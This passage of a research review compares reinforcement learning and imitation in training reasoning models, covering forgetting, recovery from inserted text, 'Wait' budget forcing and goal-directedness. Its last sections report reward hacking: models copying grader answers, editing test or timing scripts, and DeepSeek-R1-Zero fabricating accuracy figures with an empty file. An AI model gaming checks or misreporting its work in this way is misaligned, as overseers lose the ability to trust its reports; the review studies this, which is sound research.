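$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big],$$

where $x$ is a question from the new task, $\pi_0$ the model before training and $\pi$ the model afterwards. No data from the old tasks enters the formula. In a small image-recognition experiment, this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models it accounted for 71%.

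Reinforcement learning can reward any correct solution, whereas copying trains a model to reproduce the teacher's particular one. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly by algebra 30% of the time and by trial and error 10% of the time, and fails the other 60%. If reinforcement learning removes the failures and keeps the ratio between the two methods, the model will use algebra 75% of the time and trial and error 25%. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{trained} \,\|\, \text{original})$ is then $\ln(1/0.4)$, or about 0.92. A student that copies a teacher who always uses trial and error will be equally accurate, but its divergence from the original will be $\ln(1/0.1)$, or about 2.30.

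Shenfeld and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning converges to the correct policy closest to the original. (The proof measures KL from the trained model's side, as in the example. The formula for forgetting measures it from the original model's side, which predicted forgetting slightly better.)

They also tested whether GRPO causes less forgetting because it uses the model's failures. A simpler method that trained only on the model's own correct attempts preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. A method that used both good and bad examples from other sources caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The difference therefore came from training on the model's own text. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that training on failures did matter for learning valid new steps, but it apparently isn't needed to preserve old skills.

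Copying doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on text from an RL-trained model, it learned and forgot about as much as with reinforcement learning. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting. By this account, the risk comes from copying a teacher whose text is far from the student's own. This fits Huan's results on IFEval, where the KL divergence from the original model was 0.283 for the student trained on short solutions and only 0.019 for the RL-trained model.

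A small KL distance from the original model explains why a trained model keeps its old abilities, but not why it improves at new tasks. For example, Huan's RL-trained model gained 11 points in programming after training only on mathematics problems.

### Recovering from inserted reasoning

None of the experiments so far tests whether a model can return from a wrong turn that it has never seen before. Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested this by inserting misleading text into a model's trace:

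1. The model solves a problem correctly, and a program keeps only the beginning of its trace, or none of it.
2. The program adds the opening fifth of a trace that the same model wrote for a different problem.
3. The model continues from there. It recovers if it still gives the right answer to the original problem.

In the paper's illustration, a model is solving an equation when inserted text changes the subject to carbon dating. The model continues with carbon dating and answers that the maximum age is 350 years.

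Li and Goyal tested 15 publicly available models. The table shows eight of them, with each model's average score on five mathematics tests and how often it recovered on problems that all 15 could reliably solve.

| Model | Reasoning training | Average score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | SFT on traces | 47.5 | 60.6 |
| DeepMath-1.5B | RL on the model above | 54.8 | 88.0 |
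| DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL on the same model | 55.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Distillation | 59.9 | 98.4 |
| LIMO | SFT on 817 examples | 67.3 | 29.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | SFT on traces | 72.3 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | RL | 81.0 | 71.8 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | SFT on traces, then RL | 82.6 | 33.4 |

A model's ordinary accuracy does little to predict whether it recovers. AM-Thinking scores highest of all 15 models but recovers in only a third of cases, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B almost always recovers. The type of training doesn't predict recovery either. Qwen3-1.7B learned by distillation and AM-Thinking's training included RL, but Li and Goyal found no consistent advantage for either method across the released models.

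Other groups used reinforcement learning to train two models from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student. Their recovery was 22 and 27 points higher than the student's. On programming problems, recovery rose from 40.6% to 65.1% in one model and 74.6% in the other. All three models share the same copied traces, so the later training is a likely cause of the difference.

Li and Goyal's own experiments support this. They trained student models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on correct traces from AM-Thinking, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The students trained on AM-Thinking's traces recovered significantly less often than the others, although all did about equally well on MATH500. Students can evidently pick up a weakness from a teacher's traces even when every trace ends in the right answer.

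Once further SFT no longer helped AM-Thinking's students, the team trained them with reinforcement learning on about 8,000 MATH problems. Recovery improved by 15% to 29%, enough to close the gap with the other students, while ordinary scores rose by only 5% to 8%. Li and Goyal suspect that recovery improved because the students were exposed to failed attempts, but they did not test this. AM-Thinking's own history shows that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee good recovery.

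Recovery varied widely between saved versions of the same student when the training set was a small collection of hard problems, either LIMO's 817 examples or 600 chosen by similar rules. This happened even when the versions had similar MATH500 scores. Recovery varied much less in students trained on 8,000 or more examples. LIMO's poor result in the table may therefore be partly an accident of which version its developers released.

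The inserted text belongs to another problem, so the model has to detect that it is working on the wrong question. This may be easier than finding a false step in an argument that otherwise makes sense. Models had the most trouble when the text was inserted at the start, before they had restated the question. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original trace, which restated the question, average recovery rose above 83.5% for every model except LIMO and AM-Thinking.

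Models were much worse at using help. Li and Goyal chose mathematics problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts, and began its trace with part of a correct trace from a stronger model. No model solved more than 9.2% of the problems that were hard for all ten. Models solved an average of 26.7% of their own hard problems, but 18.6% of the inserted traces already contained the answer. Models sometimes backtracked unnecessarily, rejecting a correct answer in the text and going on to a wrong one. Having the student's own teacher write the opening did not improve the results.

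### Backtracking in quantum field theory

In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured both transfer and backtracking. They had language models write physics problems at three levels of difficulty. The solution to each problem is a short program that calculates the answer, so another program can check the result. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the easy problems, either with GRPO or by SFT on correct traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B.

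| Test problems | Before training | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 39.4 | 54.1 | 58.4 |
| Medium | 26.7 | 43.2 | 45.4 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| From textbooks and lecture notes | 8.8 | 14.4 | 10.1 |
| From research papers | 19.1 | 25.0 | 19.5 |
| TPBench, a theoretical physics test | 25.7 | 31.4 | 29.0 |

SFT did at least as well as reinforcement learning on the easy and medium problems, which came from the same source as the training data. Reinforcement learning did better on human-written problems. Its lead is well beyond the statistical uncertainty for the textbook problems and the research papers, but not for TPBench. The comparison is a little unfair to SFT, because students trained on the medium problems or on all three levels did better on these outside tests than the student shown in the table.

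The team then counted backtracks in 100 attempts at each of the 80 easy test problems, using 13 patterns that match phrases such as "Wait, no" and "I made a mistake".

| Backtracks per trace | Before training | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| Correct attempts | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| Wrong attempts | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |

The starting model was a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it had already learned to backtrack by copying DeepSeek-R1's traces. The figures show what happened to this imitated backtracking after a round of reinforcement learning or a second round of copying from a different teacher. They don't compare it with backtracking learned from reward alone.

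Woodward and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning moved backtracking toward problems the model can solve. The total hardly changed, but correct attempts now contained more of it and wrong attempts less. However, the RL-trained model also solves more problems, which changes the attempts that go into each average. About 15 in every 100 attempts went from wrong to right. If these attempts had as many backtracks as the starting model's average failure, and nothing else changed, the average for correct attempts would become

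$$\frac{39.4 \times 12.9 + 14.7 \times 31.4}{54.1} \approx 17.9.$$

That is about two-thirds of the way from 12.9 to 20.6. The same calculation for trace length predicts about 5,170 tokens per correct attempt, up from 3,594, and the actual figure was 5,399. Much of the apparent shift could therefore come from the model now solving problems that always needed long traces. Comparing correct attempts at the same problem before and after training would show how much of the shift remains.

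After SFT, traces were longer (8,361 tokens on average, up from 7,148) but had far fewer backtracks. Solving more problems can't explain this decline, because by the same calculation it should have raised the average number of backtracks in correct attempts to about 19, and that average fell to 10.4. Accuracy on the easy problems still rose by 19 points, so a model can improve a great deal on familiar problems while backtracking less. On ten problems where both methods brought large gains, major factual errors, such as misremembered physics, fell by about half in the remaining wrong attempts. Better subject knowledge may explain more of the improvement than any change in backtracking.

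The choice of training traces may have caused the decline in backtracking. Woodward and colleagues kept only the teacher's correct attempts, and the starting model's correct attempts contained fewer than half as many backtracks as its wrong ones. If the same is true of the teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, keeping only correct attempts removed many of the traces with the most backtracking. The teacher may also word its corrections differently, in which case the 13 patterns would miss some of the corrections the student copied.

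## Making a model think longer by appending "Wait"

The models in these tests reconsidered on their own. A program can also force a model to reconsider by blocking the end of its trace and adding the word "Wait". *s1* introduced this technique, called budget forcing, and reported a gain of two problems on AIME 2024. Later experiments found that adding "Wait" a few times can raise scores, mostly on easier tests, but adding it many times can lower them. A model that corrects itself after "Wait" can use the cue, but it might never have found the error without it.

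### How budget forcing works

A reasoning model ends its trace by producing a special marker, then writes its answer. Budget forcing controls the length of the trace through this marker:

1. If the trace reaches a maximum length, the program inserts the marker itself, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". The model then has to give its best answer so far.
2. If the model produces the marker too early, the program discards it and adds "Wait" to the trace. The model continues from there.
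3. The program repeats step 2 a set number of times, then lets the trace end.

Appending "Wait" changes which tokens are likely to come next, while the model's parameters stay the same. In the traces that s1 copied, "Wait" usually comes before a check of the earlier reasoning, so SFT has made such a check the likely continuation. The program adds the word whether or not the answer is right, so the word carries no information about errors.

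In the paper's example, the model has to count the r's in "raspberry". It goes through the word letter by letter but skips one of the two adjacent r's and arrives at two. When it is about to end its trace, the program blocks the marker and adds "Wait". The model then rereads the question, spells the word again and counts three. In its response, the model attributes the first answer to "a quick reading of the word", which is a poor description of a letter-by-letter count that missed a letter.

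### Two problems out of thirty

With budget forcing, s1's score rose from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 (from 15 problems to 17), from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH500, and from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. Appending "Wait" accounts for only part of these gains. A limit of about 30,000 tokens, without appending "Wait", gives 93.0% on MATH500 and 57.6% on GPQA Diamond, because it makes the model give its best guess when it is stuck in a loop.

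The AIME gain is small compared with the uncertainty of a single score. For a model that solves half of 30 problems, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091,$$

or about 9 points, and the gain is 6.7. This comparison is too pessimistic, however, because both runs used the same problems, and a problem that is hard in one run is usually hard in the other. A paired test looks only at the problems whose result changed. Suppose that two problems went from wrong to right and none went the other way. If "Wait" had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and two changes would agree half the time. It would take six changes in the same direction, with none against, to pass the usual 5% threshold.

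*s1* also compared different words, extending each trace twice.

| Added text | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extension | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Extension with no added text | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

"Wait" beats "Hmm" by one AIME problem and ties with it on the other two tests, so these results give little reason to prefer it. Blocking the marker without adding a cue had a larger effect, losing 14 problems on MATH500 and 5 on GPQA Diamond, which suggests that a model needs some cue to use the extra length well.

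The AIME score rose with more extensions but levelled off at six, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

### Cutting traces short and drawing them out

*s1* is best known for a graph in which accuracy rises with the length of the trace. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, attributes most of that rise to cutting traces short. Wu found the same kind of curve in ordinary models such as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had no training on long reasoning traces, when a program stopped them after 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens. Any model that needs more tokens than the limit allows will do worse. The graph looks like the one for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose scores and trace lengths grew together as training improved the model, but s1's graph mostly shows how tighter token limits lower the accuracy of a model that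 has already been trained.

Choosing traces by their natural length gives the opposite result. When the s1 team resampled each answer until its trace fell below a limit, scores fell as the limit rose. On one problem, the trace under the 4,000-token limit went straight to the right approach, while the one under the 8,000-token limit backtracked a lot and reached a wrong answer. The team suspects that short traces tend to take the right approach from the start. A correlation between length and accuracy in ordinary traces therefore can't show what happens when a program makes the same trace longer.

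To study the effect of lengthening a model's thinking, Wu looked at s1's published outputs on AIME 2024 with up to seven "Wait"s. Most answers never changed, but a few switched back and forth. Of two problems with switching answers, the model solved only the first after one "Wait" and only the second after two. The total score rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth. A user who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop.

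Wu also tried "Wait" on four other models, running the 30 AIME problems three times on most of them. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model kept its answer in 89 of 90 cases after the first "Wait", and its accuracy stayed at 77.8%. After the second "Wait", 55.6% of its responses repeated the previous one word for word. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct changed its answer in 30% of cases after the first "Wait", and its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 18.9% after the second.

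Wu added "Wait" to finished responses from these four models and sent the whole conversation back to them, whereas s1's budget forcing adds it before the model leaves its reasoning trace. A model that has already presented a complete solution may be more likely to repeat it. The 98.9% figure is therefore good evidence about re-prompting, but the same model may change its answer more often within a trace than this figure suggests.

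### When more "Wait"s do harm

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applied s1's procedure to three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 82.2% with its usual traces, which averaged 385 tokens. Appending "Wait" a few times raised the average length to 1,100 tokens and accuracy to 87.3%. At 15,980 tokens, accuracy had dropped to 70.3%. Accuracy also rose and then fell with the other models and tests, though on MATH500 it rose by only 1.5 points.

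Ghosal and colleagues explain this pattern by the spread of the model's answers. In their simplified model, an answer is a point on a line. The model's answers follow one bell curve, and the reward follows another. Let $d$ be the distance between the centers of the two curves and $v$ the sum of their variances, which grows as the answers spread out. The expected reward is

$$\frac{e^{-d^2/(2v)}}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}.$$

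This is highest when $v = d^2$. If the model's answers center on the wrong place, spreading them out brings more of them near the reward, until the spread is so wide that most miss it. The team also measured the entropy of the final answers, which is higher when repeated samples disagree more. On GSM8K, it rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as traces grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens.

They conclude that the early gains are largely an illusion caused by randomness. Given the measured spread, randomness is a plausible explanation for the later decline, but it doesn't explain the gains well. An arithmetic answer gets no credit for being close, so a model that changed its answers at random would rarely reach the right number, and it would lose many of the 82% of problems it already solved. To gain five points, the real model must have corrected more answers than it spoiled.

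Their case against using computation on one long trace is stronger. With a budget of 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, extending a single trace lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 11.8%, while generating several independent traces and taking the most common answer raised it by 10.1%. *s1* had come to the opposite conclusion about voting, but it took the votes from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct without s1's fine-tuning, so its comparison mixes the effect of the fine-tuning with the effect of the method.

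Independent attempts have an advantage after an early mistake because a new attempt starts without it. A model that extends a single trace can recover only by revising its own work, as Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*.

Researchers were still studying the problem in newer models in 2026. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes extra reasoning that merely wastes tokens from extra reasoning that makes a correct answer wrong. A method that only saves tokens may do nothing about the second kind.

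### A trained replacement for "Wait"

If the cue matters, there may be a better one than any English word. In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) added a new token to the vocabulary and used it in place of "Wait". A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. They started the new token's embedding as a copy of the one for "Wait", then trained only this embedding, using GRPO on 40,000 mathematics questions and rewarding correct answers in the right format.

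They tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, allowing up to three extensions and 9,216 tokens.

| Model | Test | No extension | "Wait" | Trained token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | GSM8K | 78.1 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| | MATH500 | 79.9 | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| | AIME 2024 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Qwen 7B | GSM8K | 88.8 | 91.7 | 94.9 |
| | MATH500 | 89.4 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| | AIME 2024 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 46.8 |
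| Llama 8B | GSM8K | 78.4 | 84.9 | 93.8 |
| | MATH500 | 79.6 | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| | AIME 2024 | 35.7 | 38.4 | 41.3 |

These averages are much steadier than s1's single runs, since the team sampled 64 responses to each AIME problem. "Wait" helped on GSM8K and MATH500, and the trained token helped more. On AIME 2024, neither cue made a clear difference for the two Qwen models. One likely reason is that AIME traces are long, and a trace that reaches the 9,216-token limit before the model tries to stop never receives the cue.

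The Llama model gained 15 points on GSM8K even though reinforcement learning changed only the cue and left the model frozen. The model must already have been able to solve those problems, and the trained cue was better at eliciting that ability. Because the model itself didn't change, the result still tests backtracking learned by imitation, not backtracking trained by reinforcement learning.

Ringel and colleagues also found that the scoring method can reverse the result. They used a program to check for boxed answers, then had a language model grade the responses where the program found none. With the program alone, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 66.0% on GSM8K without extension, 62.9% with "Wait" and 80.9% with the trained token. These scores made "Wait" look harmful and exaggerated the trained token's benefit, because "Wait" reduced the share of boxed answers from 83% to 77% and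 the trained token raised it to 96%. If Ghosal and colleagues used equally strict scoring, some of the decline they measured could have a similar cause.

### Training a model to keep to a length

Telling a model how long to think works poorly without training. When the prompt set a token limit, the s1 model stayed within it in only two of five test runs. When the prompt limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps.

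Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used reinforcement learning to teach this skill. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each problem, with targets between 100 and 4,000, and trained with the reward

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003\,|n_{\text{target}} - n|,$$

where $n$ is the length of the response and the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A correct answer that runs 1,000 tokens over the target earns 0.7, and a wrong answer of exactly the right length earns 0. A second version treats the target as a maximum. It multiplies the correctness term by $0.0003(n_{\text{target}} - n) + 0.5$, kept between 0 and 1, so a correct answer at the limit earns 0.5 and one that is 1,000 tokens shorter earns 0.8.

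After 700 training steps with the first reward, average response lengths were within about 3% of the target on mathematics problems but missed it by 20% to 40% on other subjects. Accuracy was only about a point lower than after similar training without length targets. The model also used the extra tokens differently from a model under budget forcing, because no program determined when it reconsidered. Relative to length, words associated with self-correction and verification were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones.

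*s1* left open whether budget forcing would work better on a model trained with reinforcement learning. Aggarwal and Welleck applied it to such a model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, as a baseline for their own method, which scored 20 to 25 points higher at 512 and 1,024 tokens. But they tested only lengths of up to 3,600 tokens, while DeepScaleR's training had allowed 24,000. Budget forcing therefore mostly cut traces short, and the result is only weak evidence about the effect of appending "Wait". DeepScaleR had also been trained to copy DeepSeek-R1's traces before its reinforcement learning. A proper test would take a distilled model and an RL-trained model from the same pretrained base and extend their traces past the point where each would normally stop.

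Other developers soon adopted trained length control. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model with both of L1's rewards and budgets of up to 16,384 tokens. In *BudgetThinker*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a program insert markers into the trace to show how much of the budget was left, and trained models to use them, first by SFT and then by GRPO. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model kept to its budget more reliably and usually did better on MATH500. But on the harder AIME 2024, with a budget of 10,000 tokens, it scored 28.9%, the same as the original model.

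### What a correction after "Wait" shows

To correct an error without help, a model has to interrupt itself, find the mistake and fix it. Budget forcing does the interrupting. In the "raspberry" example, the model had already tried to end its trace with the answer 2, and without budget forcing it would have given that answer. The correction shows that the model could count the letters properly when prompted to look again, but not that it would have noticed the error by itself.

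Even so, "Wait" leaves the model with something to decide, because the program adds it after right answers as well as wrong ones. Let $a$ be the accuracy before the cue, $f$ the share of wrong answers that become right and $h$ the share of right answers that become wrong. The new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-h) + (1-a)f,$$

which is higher than before only if $(1-a)f > ah$. If a model is right 90% of the time, it has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. This makes improvement harder for a model that is already accurate. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, Gemini failed to meet this condition before its training in self-correction.

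Ringel and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of these rates. With the trained token, the 1.5-billion-parameter model changed a wrong answer to a right one on about 7% of GSM8K attempts and did the reverse on about 2%. Since its accuracy started at 78%, it corrected roughly a third of its wrong answers and spoiled about one in forty of its right ones. It could therefore distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well when prompted to recheck them. On AIME 2024, each kind of change occurred on 9% of attempts, so they cancelled out.

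If $f$ and $h$ were the same for every problem and every "Wait", and added up to less than 1, the formula implies that appending more "Wait"s would move accuracy steadily toward $f/(f+h)$. Ghosal and colleagues instead found that accuracy rose and then fell, so the rates must differ between problems or get worse as the "Wait"s accumulate. The loops in s1's traces make the second explanation plausible.

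None of these rates measures whether a model detects its own errors. Testing that requires letting the model interrupt itself. Kou and colleagues did this by counting how often OLMo-3 generated "wait" on its own after a planted arithmetic error.

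## Whether backtracking carries a goal with it

A model that backtracks from a dead end seems to be pursuing a goal, and the last line of the Countdown trace states that 16 is the target. But a model could write that line out of habit, or because reaching 16 governs its search, or because reaching 16 serves an aim it also has in other tasks.

### Three things a goal could mean

The weakest claim is that the trace contains words that mention a target or purpose. A stronger claim is that success on the current problem guides the model, so that it turns back when a line of work fails and stops when one succeeds. The strongest is that the model favors some outcome across tasks, whatever the current prompt asks for.

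Changing the puzzle's target to 20 while keeping the same numbers distinguishes a model that has learned only to talk about the goal from one whose search is steered by success. The search should now end with 18 + 2 instead of 18 − 2. The first model might still write "18 − 2 = 16, and 16 is the target", while the second would switch to 18 + 2.

A model's standing aim can be seen only by comparing its behavior across different tasks. For example, a model that aims to have its answers marked correct would search for the target in ordinary Countdown, like any other good solver. If it could also edit the program that marks the answers, it might do that instead, both in Countdown and in a programming task.

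| Test | Goal talk only | Steered by success on the problem | Standing aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does backtracking follow errors? | Only where similar text usually has it | Yes, more often than after correct steps | Yes, when the error matters to the aim |
| Does it stop on success? | Not reliably | Yes, once a check confirms the answer | Only if solving the problem satisfies the aim |
| Does the model find routes absent from its data? | Rarely, and by chance | Yes, if they solve the problem | Yes, including routes that defeat the purpose of the task |
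| What happens when the task changes? | The old phrases persist | The model adopts the new target | The same outcome keeps attracting it |

These are differences in behavior, so they don't depend on how the model was trained or on whether it has anything like desires. Earlier experiments produced examples of goal talk without steering. Cai's model, trained on shuffled traces, reached 933, declared a match and gave an unrelated answer. Huan's distilled student wrote "Wait" six times in a resignation email. Other results fit steering better. OLMo-3 wrote "wait" more often after planted errors than after correct work, and reinforcement learning increased the difference.

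Li and Goyal inserted distracting text to test whether a model would return to the original problem. A model that switches to a question about carbon dating and answers it has lost its original goal, even if its new reasoning is sensible. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered more often than not, so copying traces had given it some ability to return to the problem. Its two RL-trained versions recovered even more often.

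### Whether imitation can produce steering

There is a simple argument that copying a teacher's backtracking can't give the student a goal. SFT only trains the student to predict the teacher's text, whether or not the answer is right, and nothing the student does during training has any consequences. On this view, the student learns to predict goal-directed text without acquiring the goal.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a safer "Scientist AI" that would help with research without acting as an agent. One proposed safeguard against agency emerging is a training objective that does not depend on interactions with the real world. SFT on stored traces has that property too. But the comparison is limited, because a developer who copies reasoning traces wants the student to act like the teacher, and then lets it continue from its own text.

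The weather comparison also fails in an important way, because predicting a storm doesn't cause one, but when a program samples a predicted reasoning step and appends it to the trace, the model has taken that step. If the predictions are good enough, the resulting search will turn back after errors and stop at the target.

To predict well, the student must also use the target. Suppose that a clean Countdown solution has reached 18 and 2. The last step could give 20, 16, 36 or 9, and only the target determines which one the training text contains. If the four endings are equally common, a student that ignores the target can do no better than assign each a probability of 1/4, for a loss of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Using the target can bring this loss close to zero. SFT therefore trains the student to choose its next step according to the target, even without a reward.

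The traces also reflect earlier selection by reward. DeepSeek-R1 learned largely through reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek then filtered the model's reasoning traces for correct answers. Wei and Kim proved for their graph that SFT on traces from an RL-trained model passes on that model's efficient search. So the student can acquire steering that another model learned through reward.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested imitation of a goal-directed process directly. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to copy a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function,

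$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top}A(x-b),$$

where $x$ is the current position, $b$ the lowest point and $A$ a matrix that sets the shape of the bowl. They made the bowl 50 times as steep in one direction as in another, so the way down is awkward. The program moves a fixed distance in the steepest direction at each step. The training examples pair positions with the program's next moves, written out as digits, and the model learns them by next-token prediction. In the test, the model starts somewhere new and follows its own moves.

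Larger models got closer to the lowest point. Hägele and colleagues divided the remaining error into bias, the error of the model's average result, and variance, the scatter around that average. Both shrank as the models grew, but bias shrank much faster. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. Small models followed the correct path for a while, then could no longer follow it and stalled.

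This is good evidence that imitation can produce steering, because the models approached the target from positions their own imperfect moves had led to. It is weaker evidence that they could pursue any target they were given. The experiment used a single objective, so a model could learn which way to move at each position without representing the lowest point as something to reach. Moving $b$ and stating its new position in the input would test this, as changing 16 to 20 would in Countdown.

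### What reward selects for

Outcome RL seems more directly connected to goals, because it strengthens whatever leads to success. A model's own attempts can also include routes that no teacher took. After GRPO began rewarding correct answers, Qin's Countdown model moved away from the search it had copied and solved more puzzles than that search did. We would expect new routes like this if the model were steering toward a goal.

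But a reward for the final answer doesn't determine which method the model learns. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a paper about shortcuts on difficult science questions, conjectures that such a reward favors guessing and checking over giving up, and that it doesn't distinguish an answer the model derived from one it found by search. The paper doesn't test this with a training experiment. The distinction hardly matters in Countdown, where guessing and checking is a legitimate way to play, but it can matter a great deal in science. A model that backtracks through candidate answers until one fits is guided by success on the problem, though perhaps not in the way its developers intended.

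Alex Turner argues in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that a model trained with rewards need not represent reward or try to obtain it. In his account, reward changes the model's parameters during training, reinforcing the computations that led to it. He gives the example of an agent that has been rewarded for eating pizza. A "reward optimizer" would reliably choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward, while an agent that had merely learned to seek pizza would choose the pizza.

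*Two Notions of a Goal* draws a similar distinction between target states and success metrics. In Countdown, 16 is a target state, which the model can use to choose its next step. The reward of 1 is a success metric, which the training algorithm uses to change the model. After training, the algorithm no longer runs, so any goal the model still pursues has to come from what it has learned.

*When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?*, a question on an online forum, reports that the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Part of the disagreement is about scope. Turner later added a note limiting his essay to methods such as PPO that adjust a model's behavior directly and don't plan with a learned model of the world. GRPO is a method of this kind, so his argument covers the training in this report. It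 doesn't cover an algorithm that plans by predicting future rewards, because such an algorithm uses reward to choose its actions.

Even within that scope, Turner's argument shows that a model need not aim at reward, but it doesn't rule out that one will. If the checking program never makes a mistake and the model can't tamper with it, a model that aims at 16 and a model that aims at whatever the program accepts get the same rewards, so GRPO doesn't select for one over the other. To find out which one training has produced, an experimenter has to put the model in a situation where passing the check and doing the task require different actions.

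### When the check and the task come apart

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests 13 models in such situations. Each model uses files and programming tools for tasks such as analyzing logs or speeding up code. It can do the task properly or take a shortcut, which is called reward hacking. For example, it can copy answers from a file meant for the grader or change the script that measures speed. A program detects reward hacking from a record of the model's commands, and a manual review of 100 runs found three false alarms and no missed cases.

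In one task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small predictive model in five steps. It read the checking script and worked out that the script never opened the trained model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty file. In its trace, it described this as prioritizing a valid submission because time was short.

The table shows how often five of the models used shortcuts, in percent. The hard versions of the tasks take more work to solve honestly but offer the same shortcuts.

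| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

DeepSeek-V3 started from the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but its later training focused on SFT. The gap in reward hacking between the two models is far too large to be due to chance and appears in all four families of tasks. Thaman treats it as strong evidence that RL-dominated training is associated with reward hacking, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because the models' training differed in more than one way.

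The comparison also leaves out the pretrained model, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to look for shortcuts or V3's further training suppressed a habit that the pretrained model already had. Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to a high rate of shortcuts, either. The two Claude 4.5 models used none on the standard tasks, though Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one part of a broader training process for them.

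The empty file is the kind of choice Turner's definition of a reward optimizer describes, because the model got approval without doing the work. But R1-Zero used no shortcut in 86% of the standard tasks. When Thaman closed off the shortcuts, the average shortcut rate across all models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks they completed hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). A model with a strong aim of passing the check by any means might have looked harder for another shortcut. These models mostly did the task honestly, which suggests that they try to pass the check on the present problem by whichever route looks easier.

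The benchmark included no distilled reasoning models, so it can't show whether students copy this tendency to take shortcuts. Public models trained from Qwen2.5-32B by distillation and by reinforcement learning already exist, so the two methods could be compared.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) comes closer to that question and uses the same puzzle. The model can either solve the arithmetic or manipulate the program that tests the solution, so *Countdown-Code* measures both whether the tests pass and whether the mathematics is correct. It first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 traces, of which 1.2% (fewer than 200) contained a hack. It then trained them with GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles, rewarding passed tests and correct format and using the correctness of the mathematics only for evaluation. The few hacked traces strongly influenced the later reinforcement learning, including in models that had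 previously resisted hacking.

The earlier model of how reward strengthens a rare return explains why so few examples can matter. Suppose SFT leaves a model hacking in 1.2% of its attempts. With 16 attempts per puzzle, as in R1-Zero's training, about 18% of groups would contain at least one hack. On a puzzle the model can't solve, only the hack would pass, so GRPO would give it a large positive advantage. The model learned to hack by copying, and reward then made hacking common, just as it did with backtracking in the experiments that primed Llama.

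This result is evidence against the idea that goals come only from reward and that copied traces are harmless. But it concerns one trick in one environment. The copied traces showed the trick explicitly, and reinforcement learning then rewarded it, so the experiment doesn't show that the models acquired a lasting goal.

### Tendencies that pass through correct traces

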